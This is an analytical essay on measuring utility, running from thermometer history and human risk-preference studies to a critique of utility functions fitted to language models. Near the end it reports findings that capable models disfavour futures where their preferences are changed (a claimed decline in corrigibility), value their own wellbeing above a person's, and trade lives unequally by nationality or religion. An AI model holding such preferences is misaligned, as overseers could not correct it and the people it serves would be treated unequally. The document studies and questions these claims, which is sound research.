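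Researchers can measure utility partly the way they measure temperature. A person's choices between drinks rank the drinks, much as a thermoscope ranks temperatures without giving them numbers. Setting the utility of water at 0 and tea at 1 provides two fixed points. These hold only for that person, whereas water boils at the same temperature for everyone at a given pressure. The person's choices involving lotteries over water and tea then provide utilities for the drinks ranked between them.

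Regnault's check also has a counterpart for utilities. Suppose a person is indifferent between coffee and a 75% chance of tea, and between juice and a 90% chance of tea, with water otherwise. If water has utility 0 and tea has utility 1, coffee has utility 0.75 and juice 0.9. The person should then be indifferent between coffee and an 83% chance of juice, with water otherwise, because 0.75/0.9 ≈ 0.83. If the person is instead indifferent at 70%, no expected-utility scale fits all three answers.

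Decision theory does not yet have an equivalent of Kelvin's step. A person whose choices pass this check on the scale that averages utilities also passes on the scale that multiplies powers of utilities, and the two scales give different gaps between utilities. Physicists could choose between temperature scales because they had a well-tested theory connecting temperature to heat and work, which they could measure in other ways. Decision theorists have no equally well-tested theory connecting utility to something else.

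A person may also treat the same option differently from one question to the next. Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove (2001), in *The Domain and Interpretation of Utility Functions*, compare this to a balance hidden in a box, whose arms may have different lengths and whose tilt represents the person's choice. Suppose the left arm is 3 units long and the right arm 2. A 5-gram weight on the left has a turning effect of 15, compared with 12 for a 6-gram weight on the right, so the balance tips toward the lighter weight. We can still test whether another object has the same mass as the 5-gram weight by putting it in that weight's place. If the balance behaves exactly as before, the two masses are equal, whatever the lengths of the arms.

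Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove think this could explain why people may choose cleaner air over a video recorder when they compare the two directly, yet put a higher price on the recorder. Each option has a definite utility, but the person treats the options differently when comparing than when pricing. They leave open whether an observer could measure this bias from behaviour alone. That would be difficult because a person's bias, unlike the length of a balance's arms, might change with every question, and if it can change freely, any set of choices fits any utilities.

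### Five tests

The history of the thermometer suggests several tests for a fitted utility function, and the problems with closing assumptions and unobserved causes suggest others:

- **Refutation:** the choices could have contradicted the model. If no choices could have done so, a good fit shows only that the model is flexible.
- **Wording:** the result stays about the same when researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. If it doesn't, the function partly describes the question.
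- **Agreement:** different methods give about the same result for the same chooser. If they don't, at least one of them fails to measure the intended quantity, or there are several quantities with the same name.
- **Prediction:** a function fitted to one kind of choice predicts choices of another kind. If it doesn't, it only summarises how the chooser behaves in one task.
- **Cause:** changing the internal state that supposedly produces the choices changes them in the way the function implies. If it doesn't, the function doesn't describe that state, or at least the state isn't what causes the choices.

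The test of cause is the hardest to carry out on people, but researchers can manage simple versions. If a person's utility for water reflects her thirst, giving her salty crisps should make her pay more for water and no more for a pen. (With a language model, researchers can intervene directly on the activity inside the network.)

| Test | Behaviourist | Mentalist | Dispositional | Instrumentalist |
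|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Wording | Needed to generalise beyond one wording | Needed | Needed | Needed if the forecasts cover other wordings |
| Agreement | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Prediction | Needed to generalise beyond one kind of choice | Needed | Needed | Needed for the choices of interest |
| Cause | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

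A behaviourist doesn't need different methods of measuring utility to agree if each method is treated as defining its own quantity, as Bridgman treated the lengths measured by surveyors and astronomers. But this means giving up the idea that a person has one utility function, which is a problem for most economists who measure utility, because they want to use the result in other settings. On the dispositional reading, something must produce the choices, but researchers don't need to know what it is.

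A mentalist has the most to prove, because the buyer who always spends 40% of income on one good could pass the tests of refutation, wording and prediction purely from habit. A failed test is also ambiguous, because the mental state might be stable and the questionnaire a bad way of measuring it. For the same reason, disagreement between mercury thermometers didn't show that temperature didn't exist.

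### Measuring the same people in different ways

In expected utility theory, someone who prefers a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing has a utility function for money that flattens out as the amount rises. The more the curve bends, the more cautious the person is. If each person has one such curve, different methods of measuring attitudes to risk should find roughly the same amount of bend for that person, or at least give the same ranking of people from most to least cautious.

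In *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), Pedroni, Frey and colleagues tested this with 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, who each completed six tasks for real money. In one task, people pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning a little with each pump but losing that balloon's earnings if it burst. In another, they turned over cards, winning points until they stopped or hit a losing card. The other four tasks were different kinds of choices between gambles.

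Pedroni and colleagues classed people as risk-averse if they took less risk than someone maximising average winnings would, and risk-seeking if they took more. Everyone looked risk-averse on the balloon task, while 79% looked risk-seeking on the card task. Only 13% of people fell into the same category on all six tasks. When the researchers randomly shuffled participants' results within each task, 9% still did, so most of this agreement could be due to chance.

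The order of people also differed a lot between tasks. The rank correlation between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, where 1 means that two tasks put people in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Even at 0.34, a person's rank on one task accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks on the other.

A curved utility function might be the wrong model, so Pedroni and colleagues also fitted cumulative prospect theory to three of the tasks. This theory has a separate parameter for how heavily a person weighs losses compared with gains. The median of this parameter was 1.36 in one gambling task and 1.64 in another, but 0.43 in the card task, where people seemed to care less about losses than about gains. Individuals' fitted parameters were almost uncorrelated between tasks. They also compared prospect theory, expected utility and random choice, and the same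 model fitted best in all three tasks for only 17% of people.

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared 39 measures of risk-taking. It seems to have used the same 1,507 people, so it is not independent evidence, but it added questionnaires about willingness to take risks and about activities such as smoking, drinking and gambling. It also retested 109 people after six months.

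| Kind of measure | Average correlation with others of the same kind | Average correlation with reported risky activities | Average correlation with the same measure six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires about willingness to take risks (22) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Behaviour in tasks (9) | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Reported risky activities (8) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The tasks did worst on every comparison. Frey and colleagues found a general factor, a single score that captures what many of the measures have in common, and people's scores on it six months apart correlated at 0.85. But the factor came from the questionnaires and reported activities, and it explained little or none of the variation in people's behavior in the tasks.

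In a review of the book *Risky Curves*, Eckel (2016) describes her unpublished 2004 experiment. She and a co-author gave 115 people two tasks for money and two survey measures, then repeated all four six weeks later. Each measure gave similar results both times, but the correlations between the two tasks, and between the tasks and the surveys, ranged from −0.11 to 0.24. When Eckel showed her results to an expert on experimental methods in another field, he told her that her underlying construct needed a little work. The mercury and alcohol thermometers also gave repeatable readings that differed from each other's, but both gave the higher reading to the hotter of two things.

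### The case against fitted curves

In *Risky Curves*, Daniel Friedman (not Milton), Isaac and colleagues (2014) go further and argue that economists have failed to find utility curves that predict people's choices under risk. (Their co-author Shyam Sunder helped create the random traders.) They say that the fitted numbers change whenever the context does, and that they have seen no convincing evidence that the curves predict new choices better than naive alternatives. This criticism is serious even for an instrumentalist, who judges the curves by their predictions and doesn't care whether they are real.

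Friedman and colleagues compare fitted utility curves to phlogiston, the invisible substance that early chemists thought burning released. To make the theory fit, its supporters had to give phlogiston positive weight in charcoal and negative weight in mercury. Friedman and colleagues think economists do something similar when they add parameters to expected utility theory. They count at least six free parameters in prospect theory, which help it fit choices already observed, but they have found no evidence that it predicts an individual's behaviour in new tasks better than simpler models do.

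Friedman and Sunder (2011), in an earlier paper also called *Risky Curves*, review studies that tried to predict choices with utility curves. In one, Hans Binswanger offered more than 100 farmers in India eight options, ranging from a sure 50 points to a coin toss for 200 or nothing. The farmers became more cautious as the stakes rose. Wealth, schooling, age and caste had no significant effect on their measured risk aversion, but luck in earlier tosses did, perhaps because winners then chose riskier bets.

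Researchers wanted to know whether cautious farmers were slower to adopt the green revolution's new farming techniques. According to Friedman and Sunder, the fitted curves did not predict this at all in Binswanger's study or in a similar one by Sillers in the Philippines. Studies in El Salvador and Thailand also reached negative conclusions. Sillers's own summary was more cautious. He wrote that he had failed to produce a satisfactory test of whether risk aversion affected how much fertiliser farmers used, which isn't the same as finding no effect.

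Some results are better. In 1955, Ward Edwards fitted utility functions and subjective probabilities to the bets of five students and predicted their later choices far better than chance. But the utility functions were almost straight lines, and most of the improvement came from the probabilities. Eckel adds that some studies link measured risk aversion to people's health or financial behaviour, though she considers the evidence neither strong nor consistent. She also cites two comparisons from 1994, one covering 23 sets of laboratory data, in which expected utility theory did about as well as its rivals, but neither tested predictions outside the laboratory.

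### Replies on behalf of risk preference

One reply is that the tasks may measure the same thing badly. Noise lowers the correlation between two measures even if the underlying quantities match perfectly. The usual correction divides the correlation by the geometric mean of the two measures' reliabilities. If we use the average six-month correlations above as reliabilities, a rough calculation raises the correlation between tasks from 0.08 to about 0.17 (0.08/0.46), and the correlation between questionnaires from 0.20 to 0.29. These corrections are too large if people's attitudes really changed over the six months, because the tasks being compared took place on the same day.

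Noise therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the disagreement. Frey and colleagues applied the correction to each pair of measures, and the gap between the tasks and the other measures remained. Pedroni and colleagues found much the same result after correcting for errors. In Eckel's experiment, each measure was reliable over six weeks, so noise can hardly be the main explanation there.

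Tasks can also go wrong for reasons other than random noise. Goossens, who studied members of pension funds, suggests that people may be confused by some methods, misunderstand them or not know their own preferences. Eckel thinks simpler tasks, with even chances and round numbers, might give more consistent results, especially for people who find arithmetic difficult. Pedroni and colleagues tested whether skill with probabilities explained the inconsistencies in their data and found no significant effect. They tested young adults, though, and misunderstanding might matter more in the general population.

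People's circumstances can also be mistaken for their preferences. Eckel points out that poor people who take a small sure payment over a better gamble may urgently need that amount to pay a bill. A researcher who fits a utility function to their choices would record strong risk aversion, and might then wrongly predict that these people would stay just as cautious after paying the bill.

Another reply is that people may have different attitudes to different kinds of risk. Someone can be careful with money and reckless on a motorcycle, and expected utility theory allows this, because a utility curve for money doesn't measure how much the person enjoys speed. Besides the general factor, Frey and colleagues found separate factors for risks in health, finance, recreation, traffic and work, and one each for impulsivity and lotteries. This explains well why choices between gambles don't predict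 smoking, but not why six tasks that all paid money on the same day gave conflicting results.

The most encouraging evidence for a stable attitude to risk comes from surveys. In the table above, the questionnaires are more closely related to risky activities than the tasks are. Some of that link may arise because people reported both their attitudes and their activities, but Frey and colleagues also cite a review of impulsivity research in which self-reports had a correlation of about 0.5 with the judgements of people who knew the person, compared with about 0.1 for tasks. Self-reported self-control has also predicted outcomes such as drug use and financial security better than tasks have.

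This supports the idea that people have lasting differences in how willing they are to take risks. On the dispositional reading, that willingness could be a real preference. A questionnaire score can show that one investor is more willing to take risks than another, but it isn't a utility function, so it can't show whether either should prefer a sure $40 to a coin toss for $100. To answer that, a bank would need to fit a utility curve to choices between gambles.

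## Utility functions fitted to the answers of language models

Researchers can fit far larger utility functions to language models than to people, because a model will answer hundreds of thousands of questions, while few people would sit through more than a few dozen about gambles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted a utility function to each of 23 models (an appendix lists 33) and concluded that value systems emerge in them "in a meaningful sense". Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

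### From 500 sentences to a scale

The researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They showed a model two of these at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told it to answer with only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times, then swapped the order of the outcomes and asked ten more times. If the model picked the kayak in 17 of the 20 answers, they recorded an 85% preference for it.

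In the conference version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues say they fitted each model's utilities to 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. They first had the model compare each outcome with two others chosen at random, and fitted an initial set of utilities. A program then looked for pairs with similar fitted utilities and few comparisons, asked about up to 500 of them, and fitted the utilities again, repeating these steps until it had used all 8,965 pairs. The result was a Thurstonian model with an average utility and a variance for each outcome, or 1,000 numbers. They then checked how often the average utilities predicted the language model's majority answer on random pairs not used in the fitting.

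Each step adds an assumption:

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Describe each outcome in a sentence | The model reads the sentence as the same outcome in every question |
| Allow only "A" or "B" | The model can compare any two outcomes |
| Average over both orders | A preference for one letter says nothing about the outcomes, and cancels out |
| Ask about 7% of the pairs | The other pairs follow the same scale |
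| Fit an average and a variance | Outcomes lie on a single scale, with normal noise that is independent between outcomes |
| Score the majority answer on held-out pairs | Predicting the direction of a choice is enough |

The last assumption matters for any result that depends on the gaps between utilities. High held-out accuracy is evidence only about the order of the outcomes, because the scoring doesn't measure how strongly the model favoured the winner. Replacing utilities of 3, 2 and 1 with 100, 2 and 1 would leave the accuracy unchanged.

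### What the fitted functions look like

Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, had more predictable preferences. The correlation between MMLU score and held-out accuracy was 0.76. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, had a held-out accuracy of 92.0%, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random.

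More capable models also had fewer preference cycles among sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues report that the rate fell below 1% in the largest models. Calculated from their figures, the rate was about 2.5% for GPT-4o and about 33% for the random chooser.

They then tested whether the functions behaved like expected utilities. They added lotteries to the list of outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery from the same kind of question. In more capable models, the fitted utility was closer to the lottery's expected utility. The same was true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by the model's probabilities.

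A related test used 20 small scenarios. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. In more capable models, the utility of each starting point was more consistent with the utilities of its likely outcomes. This improvement disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict an outcome's utility from the internal activity that its description produced in a model. The probes did little better than chance on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, but almost as well as the full set of fitted utilities on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

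Finally, they asked questions with no listed options, such as which painting in a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that these results count against the view that language models merely repeat opinions from their training data. They think unrelated opinions would not fit on one scale, nor would they also obey the expected-utility formula, appear in the network's activity and carry over to open-ended answers. The conference version describes utility as a coordinate system for whatever values a system has, necessary but not sufficient for a full account of them. It also drops a word from the original conclusion that the results suggested "genuine internal utilities".

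### Other scores that would pass

Suppose a model picked whichever description sounded more pleasant and ignored what the outcome would mean for anyone. If it ranked descriptions consistently, its answers would contain no cycles, and a fitted scale would predict them very well. A low cycle rate therefore shows that one ordering dominates the answers, but not what that ordering is based on.

The ordering could also be coarse. A model could sort the 500 outcomes into six equal grades from terrible to wonderful, always pick the outcome with the better grade, and answer unpredictably within a grade. Two random outcomes have different grades about five times in six, so a fitted scale would predict 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/2, or 92%, of the model's answers. A cycle would require three outcomes of the same grade. About one triple in 36 meets that condition, and only some of those would form a cycle, so the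 cycle rate would be below 1%. Both headline results are therefore compatible with a model that reliably prefers a kayak to a disaster but has no settled preference between a kayak and a horse.

The random chooser is a weak baseline for the same reason that Becker's random households were. Predicting the answers better than it does shows that they have a pattern, but a pleasantness score could do that just as easily. The improvement with capability is also ambiguous because MMLU, the measure of capability, requires models to read a question and reply with a letter. A model that scores badly on it may answer questions about kayaks erratically because it is bad at the format.

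If a model's choices reflect how pleasant a description sounds rather than a concern for the outcome, rewriting the description in a gloomier tone should lower its utility even if the outcome stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and its smaller version with seven languages, typing errors, different labels for the options and different wordings of the question, and found that each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. These checks are useful, but they don't vary the tone of the descriptions.

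A model might also be predicting what a typical person would say. More capable models had more similar fitted utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models were trained on overlapping text. They rightly reply that a utility function has much more structure than a simple bias, but human preferences have structure too, and a model that predicted them well would reproduce that structure.

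In one of their own experiments, they told Llama-3.3-70B that it was a particular American politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. So the same network can produce very different utility functions depending on whom it is told to imitate. The function fitted without such an instruction may describe the character that the developer trained the model to present. That character is what matters to most users, and its preferences could be real on the dispositional reading, but they would be preferences under one set of instructions.

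### What the other tests add

The lottery test deserves more weight than the cycle rate, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still fail it. The two sets of numbers for tea, coffee and water gave the same order but different predictions about lotteries. The expected-utility formula can't hold on every scale that fits the order of a model's answers, so its approximate success in capable models is some evidence that the utility gaps estimated from noise in their answers are the ones that matter for lotteries.

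It isn't independent evidence, though, because the lottery's utility comes from the same A-or-B questions and the same Thurstonian fit as the utilities of its prizes. A description that mixes a good prize with a bad one probably also sounds about half as pleasant as the good prize alone. And a small error doesn't require much precision, since a model that placed every even lottery at random between its two prizes would be wrong by only a quarter of the gap on average. A better check would find the probability at which the model is indifferent between a lottery and a sure outcome, calculate the outcome's position from that probability alone, and compare it with the position that the noise implies.

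The probes can predict large models' answers from the models' internal activity. This would be expected if the network computes its answers from some evaluation of the text, but that evaluation could be of pleasantness. A probe also reads the activity without changing it, so this result doesn't show that what the probe reads causes the answers.

Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's weights by training Llama-3.1-8B on answers from simulated panels of American citizens. Its agreement with the panels on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The rate at which its open-ended answers matched its top-ranked option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They take this small drop as a sign that the model still used its utilities, but the match was already poor before training. The training altered the answers broadly, but it doesn't show which internal state had produced them before.

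The 60% figure for the largest models is probably far above chance, since a museum has many paintings. But fame could explain the matches, because a model that prefers famous paintings in paired questions will also tend to name a famous one when asked an open question. Both tests are conversations about hypothetical choices, so their agreement is less informative than agreement between a model's answers and its actions would be.

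Among other claims based on the same fitted functions, the paper reports that more capable models gave lower utilities to descriptions of a future in which one of their preferences had reversed, particularly when the original preference was strong. Mazeika and colleagues call this a decline in "corrigibility", meaning willingness to accept changes to one's values, but say it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

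### Answering "A" in both orders

Some models pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. When GPT-4o showed no clear preference between two outcomes, it often answered "A" whichever was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over the two orders turns either pattern into a 50/50 split, which counts as a tie in the Thurstonian model.

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that can't answer "neither" expresses indifference by choosing the same letter whichever option is listed first. For example, when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They also found that averaging over the orders made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better across many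 models.

The car example is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers respond to the options and that the letter determines the answer only when the options are close in value. But the model can answer "A" in both orders without valuing the options equally. If the letter "A" works like a bonus added to whichever outcome has it, this will happen whenever the bonus is larger than the gap in value. The example therefore shows only that the model values the car at between $1,000 and $10,000. To test whether it values the car and $3,000 equally, one could offer $3,100 instead. If it does, it would take the money in both orders, whereas if it has a strong habit of answering "A", it would continue to do so.

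When the answers are noisy, averaging over both option orders can also shrink the gaps between fitted utilities. Suppose one outcome is better than another by 0.5, the letter "A" adds 1 to the outcome it labels, and the combined noise has a standard deviation of 1. The model then picks the better outcome 93% of the time as option A and 31% of the time as option B, an average of 62%. The fitted gap is about 0.3 instead of 0.5. A researcher could avoid this by estimating the letter's effect separately.

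The improvement in accuracy also doesn't show whether the habit expresses indifference or is just a quirk of training. Averaging removes any effect of position, so it would improve the fit in either case. The same problem arises with refusals. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the procedure with other sets of outcomes, counts each unreadable answer as half a vote for each option. A model that declined every question about whose life to save would then appear to value all the lives equally.

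### How one life comes to count as ten

The paper's best-known claim is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody needs to have seen the model make that trade. The researchers fitted utilities to outcomes in which various numbers of people from various countries were saved, then drew a curve through the results for each country:

U = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people saved, a measures how much extra people add, and b is the utility of saving one person. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers of people at which two countries' curves reach the same height.

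For simplicity, suppose a is 0.5 for both countries and b is 1.15 higher for Japan than for the United States. These numbers are illustrative, not GPT-4o's. Saving N Americans then has the same utility as saving one Japanese person when 0.5 ln N = 1.15, so ln N = 2.3 and N is about 10.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a version of the method in which every outcome's noise has a variance of 1. With that assumption, when one person from each country is at stake, such a model would pick the Japanese person with probability Φ(1.15/√2), or 79%. The same fitted function can be described as "trades ten lives for one" or as "picks one country over the other four times in five", which sounds much milder.

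The exchange rate is so large because the assumed model hardly responds to numbers. With a = 0.5, it would save two people over one from the same country only 60% of the time, and it would save ten over one 79% of the time. Holding the gap between the countries at 1.15 and changing a gives very different rates:

| a | Chooses one Japanese life over one American life | Chooses two lives over one in the same country | American lives per Japanese life |
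|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 79% | 55% | 99 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 60% | 10 |
| 1 | 79% | 69% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 79% | 84% | 1.8 |

A high exchange rate can therefore result from either a strong preference between countries or a weak response to the number of lives. The difference matters to someone who wants to save as many people as possible.

The percentages also depend on the noise. Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for each outcome. If the standard deviations were 0.3 instead of 1, the model would pick the Japanese person 99.7% of the time with the same gap of 1.15, but the exchange rate would still be ten. Readers therefore can't work out the model's answers or how firm its preference is from the rate alone.

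If the two countries have different values of a, there is no single exchange rate between them. Suppose a is 0.5 for the United States and 0.4 for Japan, with the same gap of 1.15. One Japanese life then matches ten American lives, but 100 Japanese lives match about 400, or four each. The researchers defend the curve on the grounds that it often fits very closely, and they leave out any group for which it doesn't. This is a sensible defense of the curve's shape, but a close fit to utilities derived from A-or-B questions doesn't show that the model would accept the trades the curve implies.

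"Utility Engineering" reports that, according to the utilities fitted to its answers, GPT-4o would give up about ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The paper notes that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright, and it treats the fitted exchange rates as the more revealing evidence.

### Adding a neutral option

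Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether GPT-4o's ranking of countries depended on forcing it to choose. They used the same 11 countries and asked about every pair in both orders, three times each. In one version of the question, the model rated its preference on a four-point scale with no neutral option, while the other version also let it answer "No preference".

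On a four-point scale, GPT-4o produced a ranking of countries, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it answered "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model's answers are largely constructed in response to how the question is asked, and that treating them as deep biases risks mistaking an artefact of the question format for a property of the model. They averaged ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates, so their result doesn't provide a corrected figure for the ten-to-one claim.

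Their experiment shows that the reported ranking depends on the format, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o treats the countries alike. If GPT-4o had no basis for choosing when forced to, its answers should have averaged out to a tie or followed the order of the options. Something favoured some countries over others, even if it was only the associations of their names. The neutral answer has at least two explanations. The gaps between countries may be too small to affect the answer once GPT-4o can decline to choose, like the utilities below the threshold in Benavoli and colleagues' model. Or developers may have trained GPT-4o to answer that all lives are equal, in which case it would give that answer however large the gaps were.

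One could separate these explanations by keeping the neutral option and changing the numbers. Between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person, a model with a real exchange rate of ten should have no preference. A model that values lives equally and prefers to save more of them should choose the ten. A model that answers "No preference" even to 1,000 lives against one is probably avoiding the question.

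Khan and colleagues found the same sensitivity to format. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. In another experiment, models rated job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. When the models were asked to give reasons first, the average rating moved by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1 for letters that stressed long-term or short-term aims, but by only 0.015 for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy.

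This is compatible with the high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues report between wordings. Their 500 outcomes range from an asteroid strike to a gift of $500,000, and a correlation mostly reflects large differences like these. The utilities can therefore be stable enough to rank disasters and gifts but too unstable to compare a Japanese life with an American one. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and a new wording shifts each of them at random by about 0.3. The old and new utilities would still have a correlation of 0.96, but the gap between two countries would typically move by about 0.4. With a = 0.5, this would multiply or divide their exchange rate by 2.3.

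### What the question asks

The prompt describes the two outcomes as "observations about the state of the world". It doesn't specify that the model is deciding what happens, or that the people in the other option will die. A model could answer as if asked which outcome would be better news. Someone who thought Nigerians were less likely than Americans to get good treatment might find a Nigerian's recovery better news without valuing the Nigerian more. The fitted utility would then combine a belief with a value, as Romeo's choice did.

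In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model can assume its own starting point, so one that believes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to "cancer has been cured". They report little distortion in practice. One remedy for the exchange rates is to state what happens to both groups in each option, so that saving one group clearly means losing the other. In a re-run of the released code with this change, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between countries and religions.

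Letting a model think before it answers seems to have a similar effect. In a comment quoted in the forum post *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika says that adding written reasoning brings the rates "much closer to 1". He suggests thinking of the two sets of results as "system 1 vs system 2 values", after the psychologists' distinction between quick intuition and slow deliberation. This description is fair, but it means that the model doesn't have one exchange rate. Which rate matters depends on how the model is used. A model that sorts messages with a single word may act on its quick answer, whereas one that reasons at length before recommending how to spend a hospital's budget probably won't.

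### Later uses of the method

The original study tested only models from 2024 or earlier. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a post by Arctotherium, applies a similar procedure to newer ones. The post puts GPT-4o's rate in the original study at about 20 American lives for one Nigerian life. With a = 0.5 and variances of 1, GPT-4o would choose the Nigerian 86% of the time when one life from each country is at stake, compared with 79% for a rate of ten.

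Other researchers keep the general approach but change some of the assumptions. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies it to 144 educational scenarios and asks about all 10,296 pairs ten times each, so it doesn't have to assume anything about missing pairs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* goes back to 500 items and makes 12,500 comparisons. It uses the probabilities the network assigns to each answer instead of counting sampled letters, and it fixes the variance, which halves the number of fitted parameters. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also checks whether saving more members of the same group gets a higher utility. A function that fails this check can't support an exchange rate, however well it predicts other answers.

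All of these changes keep the assumption that a single scale lies behind the answers, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges. Suppose a language model follows one ordering nine times in ten and the reverse ordering the rest of the time. Its majority answers would contain no cycles, so a single scale would predict all of them. But the language model would pick the best of three outcomes over the worst 90% of the time, the same as for neighbouring outcomes, whereas a Thurstonian model with equal variances would predict 99.5%. Researchers can look for a second ordering in frequencies like these, but they will miss it if they reduce each pair to its majority answer.

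## Whether fitted utilities predict other behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues checked their fitted functions mainly against other answers about hypothetical choices. If a function describes what a model values, it should help predict what the model does when it writes an essay, advises a user or plays a game. Several studies from 2026 test this.

### Writing for a prize

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman asked whether language models write better when success would bring about an outcome they rank highly. They fitted utilities to the A-or-B choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, in four domains. In three domains, each outcome saved a number of people of one religion, people of one nationality or animals of one species, and in the fourth the outcomes were political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of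 held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and English translations of Chinese passages for imaginary competitions. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if judges chose the model's text as the best. The model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. For example, it might argue for more bike lanes once to save 60 giant pandas and once to save a cockroach. Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes, and could declare a tie.

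Zhou and Ackerman made three further comparisons in the same way, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice. The win rates leave out ties:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for maximum effort against no such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
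| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Across 8,400 comparisons, the text for the high-ranked outcome won about 24% of the time, the text for the low-ranked outcome won about 22%, and the judges called the remaining 54% ties.

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the high-ranked outcome. This is weak evidence by itself, because each combination had only about 140 comparisons without a tie, and with the correction for 28 tests, a win rate needed to reach roughly 64% to count as reliable. The overall interval is more informative, because its upper end is 3.6 points above chance, while asking for more effort moved the win rate by 26.8 points and had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations.

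Bigger gaps in fitted utility didn't reliably lead to more wins, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. However, the win rate was 57.3% in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps. In a post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman attributes this to the political policies. The models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked very low, and no better than usual for those they ranked high.

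The request for effort may have worked partly as an instruction about style. It lengthened essays and failure reports by about 17 and 66 words respectively, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. A model can follow such an instruction without wanting anything, so the comparison shows that writing quality could change, but not that a motive could change it.

### Why the prize might not matter

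The fitted utilities might be an artefact of the A-or-B questions, like the ranking of countries that disappeared when GPT-4o could answer "No preference". They might describe real preferences that guide a model's judgements without making it try harder. Or these preferences might be able to motivate a model, but not when the incentive is a gift from an imaginary sponsor.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the questionnaires don't measure the kind of desires that motivate people and animals, so apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. The evidence supports the first claim for these models and writing tasks, but the second doesn't seem to follow, because a model that ranks job applicants can treat them unequally without trying harder for any of them.

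A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggested that the models could tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful prizes, such as funding for biological weapons, did change the texts, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The second point is better evidence, because a model that has learned to avoid helping with weapons might write a worse essay for a harmful sponsor even if it thinks the sponsor is fictional.

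Expected utility theory doesn't always predict more effort for a better prize, either. Suppose trying harder raises a writer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and that the low-ranked prize is worth 1 unit of utility more than no prize and the high-ranked prize 5 units more. Trying harder then adds 0.1 units of expected utility for the low-ranked prize and 0.5 for the high-ranked one. If the effort itself lowers the writer's utility by 0.3 units, the writer tries harder only for the high-ranked prize. If the effort doesn't lower utility at all, the writer tries harder for both prizes, and if it lowers utility by 1 unit, for neither.

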